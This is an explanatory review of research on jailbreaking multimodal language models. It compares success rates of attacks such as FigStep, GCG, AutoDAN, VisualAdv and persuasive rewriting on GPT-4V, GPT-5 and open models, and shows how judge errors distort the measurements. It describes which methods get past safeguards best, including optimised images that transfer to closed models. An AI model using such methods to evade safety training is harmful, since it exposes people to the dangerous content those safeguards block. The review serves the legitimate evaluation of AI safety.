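Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge detects, and F is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues' test of Llama Guard implies a T of 39.1% and an F of 9.0%. With those values, the expected measured rate would lie between 9.0% and 39.1% for any value of a. Chen and colleagues' results range from 0.00% to 72.53%, so Llama Guard must have made errors at different rates on their responses. Nobody has measured those rates, so there is no sound way to convert the published figures into true ones.

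If the judge's errors also differ between models, they can make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

This makes small differences in the study hard to trust. The best of the six newer judges that Mu compared still counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another, and all but one of GPT-4's scores in the study are below 3.9%. Judging by refusal words instead of Llama Guard also changes the comparison with Llama2. GPT-4 then does better than Llama2 under all four GCG suffixes, instead of worse, and Llama2's lead on the hand-crafted methods shrinks to 15 against 12.

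The largest gaps between models appear with both Llama Guard and the refusal-word check. With Vicuna as its surrogate, AutoDAN had a success rate of 57.06% on Vicuna and 0.00% on GPT-4 according to Llama Guard. The rates were 99.93% and 1.91% according to the refusal-word check. By that same check, FigStep succeeded at least 92% of the time on every open MLLM and 8.73% of the time on GPT-4V.

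## How was it received, and do later results agree?

A larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), soon supported the finding that image attacks transfer poorly. It cited Chen and colleagues as separate confirmation that this was true of VisualAdv and ImageHijacks. Two of its researchers, Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, had helped create ImageHijacks, so they were acknowledging a limit of their own method.

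### Do image attacks transfer in other tests?

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own test on more than 40 open MLLMs, which differed in their image encoders, language models and training. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful each answer was. A picture optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, whether or not its language model had been safety-trained. It didn't work on any other model, even one with the same language model or image encoder. Each picture optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight, but on none outside the group.

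One doubt about the earlier result was that it depended on MiniGPT4 as the only surrogate for images. Schaeffer and colleagues removed that doubt by getting the same result with 30 surrogates used singly and with three groups of eight. However, they tested transfer only between open models, so their work provides no direct evidence about GPT-4V.

Pictures did transfer between near-copies of a model. Four of the models started from identical components and differed only in whether they had extra training data. A picture optimised on one of them raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Pictures also worked on later versions of the same model, but less well as training went on. After three passes through the training data, the score was about 40%, against about 30% with no attack. A picture optimised on eight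 near-copies of a target worked almost perfectly on the target too. This approach failed on one target, whose developers had first trained the connector between image encoder and language model by itself.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly between models because images can vary in so many more ways than a string of text. The optimiser may therefore find an image that works only on the models it was optimised against. Qi and colleagues had used the same flexibility to explain why images make attacks easier. Neither team tested its explanation, but both could be right, since Qi's is about attacking a known model and Schaeffer's is about transferring an attack to an unknown one.

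They also cautioned that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", and said that limited computing power had kept them from trying more sophisticated methods.

Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, added a blank picture as a control, which Chen and colleagues lacked. They put 200 HarmBench questions to six open MLLMs and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. On average, the questions drew harmful answers 22.6% of the time alone and 39.9% of the time with a blank picture. With VisualAdv pictures optimised on a different model, the rate was between 36.5% and 39.8%, so the optimised pixels added nothing on average. The control matters most for LLaVA-v1.5, where a blank picture doubled the rate from 29% to 59%.

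InstructBLIP was an exception. Its rate rose from 10.5% with a blank picture to between 38% and 47.5% with pictures optimised on MiniGPT4. Qi and colleagues had found strong transfer between the same two models, so the result seems real, even if most pairs of models don't show such transfer.

### Did other researchers use the dataset?

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2024) released a rival benchmark, *JailBreakV-28K*, one day before Chen and colleagues posted their paper. It combines 2,000 harmful questions, spread fairly evenly over 16 policies, with jailbreaks and pictures to make 28,000 test cases. Both teams drew on AdvBench, but Luo and colleagues also wrote many questions of their own and filtered out generated ones that were too alike. On their measure of similarity between questions, where lower means more varied, their set scored 0.12, compared with 0.20 for SafeBench and 0.33 for AdvBench,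 two of the sources of Chen and colleagues' 1,445 questions.

The two benchmarks also test different things. Luo and colleagues tried text jailbreaks on 10 open MLLMs, which Chen and colleagues had not done. They found that prompts that jailbreak an LLM usually also jailbreak an MLLM, whether the attached picture is blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. They tested no closed models.

*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the 2,000 questions from JailBreakV-28K to test GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew on JailBreakV-28K when sorting harmful requests into categories. Neither paper used the 1,445 questions or listed the paper by Chen and colleagues among its main references.

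The same is true of Weng and colleagues, although they set out to address almost the same problem, the lack of a common test for jailbreaks. Three papers are too few to show that nobody adopted the dataset, but it evidently did not become the common standard its creators had hoped for.

### Why do the results for FigStep differ so much?

FigStep is the image attack that these teams tested most widely, and their success rates are far apart even on the same open models.

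| Model | Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard | Gong and colleagues, human readers | Weng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Weng and colleagues, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 25.90% | 84.00% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 35.99% | 68.00% | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| CogVLM | 16.36% | 87.00% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen-VL | 14.52% | Not tested | 85.5% | 42.0% |

The order of the models also differs between the studies. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Weng and colleagues found Qwen-VL far more vulnerable than MiniGPT4. MiniGPT4's answers showed that it often misunderstood the task, replying that it could not produce images, so its low rate of successful attacks reflects poor comprehension more than safety. Averaged over all the attacks Weng and colleagues tried, however, Qwen-VL was still the most resistant of their six models, which supports the ranking by Chen and colleagues,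 although the most vulnerable was LLaVA-v1.5 rather than MiniGPT4.

The results disagree most on GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues recorded a FigStep success rate of 0.07%. Gong and colleagues, who created the attack, reported 34%, compared with 18% when they asked the questions without it. A version they modified for GPT-4V reached 70%.

Part of the gap comes from the number of tries. Gong and colleagues sent each FigStep request to GPT-4V 10 times and counted the question as a success if any try worked. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

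1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This equals 34% when p is about 4%. If some questions are easier than others, the average rate for a single try would be higher, so a single try would probably have succeeded at least 4% of the time. That is much less than 34% but more than 50 times the rate Chen and colleagues found.

The choice of judge explains much of the remaining difference. Gong and colleagues had people read the answers. On three open models, an AI judge put FigStep's success 18 to 20 points lower than human readers did. Ying and colleagues provide an even clearer comparison because they had four judges score the same set of GPT-4V's answers to FigStep. The table shows their results averaged over the 10 topics in SafeBench.

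| Judge | FigStep's success on GPT-4V |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% |
| ChatGPT | 9.2% |
| Refusal-word check | 25.8% |

Using Llama Guard as the judge, Ying and colleagues got a result close to the 0.07% that Chen and colleagues reported with the same judge. Both figures may be too low, because Llama Guard tends to miss real jailbreaks.

The choice of questions also affects the results. On legal, financial and health questions, 71% of GPT-4V's answers to FigStep contained no refusal phrase, compared with an average of 6% on the other seven topics. Llama Guard classified none of the answers on those three topics as harmful. The three topics make up 30% of the questions that Gong and colleagues used, but only about 10% of the 1,445 questions in Red Teaming GPT-4V. Gong and colleagues also tested GPT-4V on only 50 questions, so the rates of 34% and 18% represent 17 and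 nine successes.

OpenAI may also have changed its defences between the tests. Gong and colleagues dated one of their successful attacks to 5 December 2023 and told OpenAI about FigStep before submitting their paper. When Ying and colleagues later tested GPT-4V, with GPT-4o as judge, the plain questions succeeded 14.6% of the time and the FigStep versions only 7.8%. They suspected that OpenAI had added a defence against this kind of attack, and said that FigStep could still have worked when it first appeared. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI can change the filters around a model without announcing it.

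Even so, the 70% figure shows that GPT-4V's near-zero rate under the original FigStep was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The figure comes from an attack that Chen and colleagues did not test, which was adapted to one target and needed only five tries per question.

### Text attacks on GPT-4V

Ying and colleagues also tried text attacks on GPT-4V, using the 520 questions in AdvBench. They optimised the attacks on Llama 2. GCG raised the attack success rate on GPT-4V by 10 percentage points, and AutoDAN raised it by 14.1. Chen and colleagues had also used Llama 2 as a surrogate, but they tested the attacks on the text-only GPT-4, where GCG succeeded 0.75% of the time and AutoDAN never succeeded.

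The difference in target may explain some of this, but the judge is again a likely cause. Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge and told it to count an attack as failed only if the answer was both related to the request and free of unsafe content. Taken literally, this means a harmless but irrelevant answer counts as a successful jailbreak. GCG's meaningless suffixes could well produce some such answers.

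Six well-known hand-written templates had a success rate of 0% on GPT-4V, lower than with no attack. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that AutoDAN failed on GPT-4 because OpenAI was blocking familiar templates. But if AutoDAN really worked on GPT-4V a few months later, changing a template's words was sometimes enough to get past the block.

The gap was much larger for attacks that rewrite the request as ordinary persuasion. One such method succeeded on 62.2% of questions with GPT-4V. The text part of Ying and colleagues' own method, which refines its prompts automatically, reached 83.1%. The earlier study's 32 methods included neither kind of attack, and its highest success rate on GPT-4 was 5.06%. Persuasive rewriting was already available, since Luo and colleagues used it in their April 2024 benchmark. Even allowing for a generous judge, GPT-4 seems to have looked so resistant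 partly because of which attacks were tested.

The two studies agree on how text and image attacks compare. Ying and colleagues found existing image attacks largely ineffective against GPT-4V and GPT-4o, while the best text attacks usually succeeded. They also found that the newer GPT-4o resisted text attacks better than GPT-4V but was more vulnerable to FigStep, an image attack. With GPT-4o as the judge, FigStep succeeded against GPT-4o 24% of the time, three times the rate for GPT-4V.

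### How do newer models compare?

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for 16 more recent MLLMs. They combined 272 harmful requests with six styles of wording, five kinds of relevant picture and two formats (typed text or text in an image), for a total of 16,320 tests per model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. The table shows nine of the models.

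| Model | How the researchers reached it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Company service | 2.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Company service | 8.96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open weights | 19.84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Company service | 30.50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Open weights | 40.64% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Company service | 42.61% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Company service | 62.02% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Open weights | 72.22% |
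| GLM-4.6V | Company service | 78.38% |

OpenAI's model, GPT-5, was again the most resistant, although it was judging its own answers. Closed models were no longer consistently more resistant than open ones. Jailbreak success rates for the eight open-weight models ranged from 19.84% to 72.22%, and several closed models did worse than the best of them. Jailbreaks succeeded three times as often on Qwen3-VL-Plus as on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from the same family. The only closed models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024 came from OpenAI, so they could not separate the effect of being closed from that of OpenAI's safety work. The newer results suggest that the developer's safety work matters more.

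Requests shown as images succeeded less often than typed ones, 40.59% against 50.70%. Models misread some of the images, but excluding those cases only narrowed the gap to 42.34% against 50.89%. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result that FigStep raised the success rate on every open model. The likely reason is that FigStep changes the wording as well as the format. When Gong and colleagues put the original question in a picture without rewording it, the attack succeeded between 0% and 26% of the time on three open models, compared with 82% to 92% for the full method.

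Adding a relevant picture to the request raised the attacker's success rate from 34.77% to between 43.22% and 47.73%, and pictures that made the request look officially approved had the largest effect. Blank or irrelevant pictures added about two percentage points at most, far less than blank pictures did in the 2024 tests by Weng and colleagues. Wording mattered more than any picture, with a gap of over 40 points between the most and least successful styles of wording.

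The most recent results challenge the finding on transfer. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested FORCE, an earlier method designed to improve transfer. FORCE pictures optimised on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 66.14% of the time on one other open model and 74.62% on another. Pictures made with the same model using the paper's own method succeeded 41.94% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than twice the rates for FigStep.

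Unlike VisualAdv and ImageHijacks, their method also learns from how target models respond to earlier pictures, so it assumes a stronger attacker than the one Chen and colleagues studied. Still, optimised pictures can now get past some leading closed models often enough to matter. The poor transfer that researchers saw in 2024 was at least partly due to their methods.
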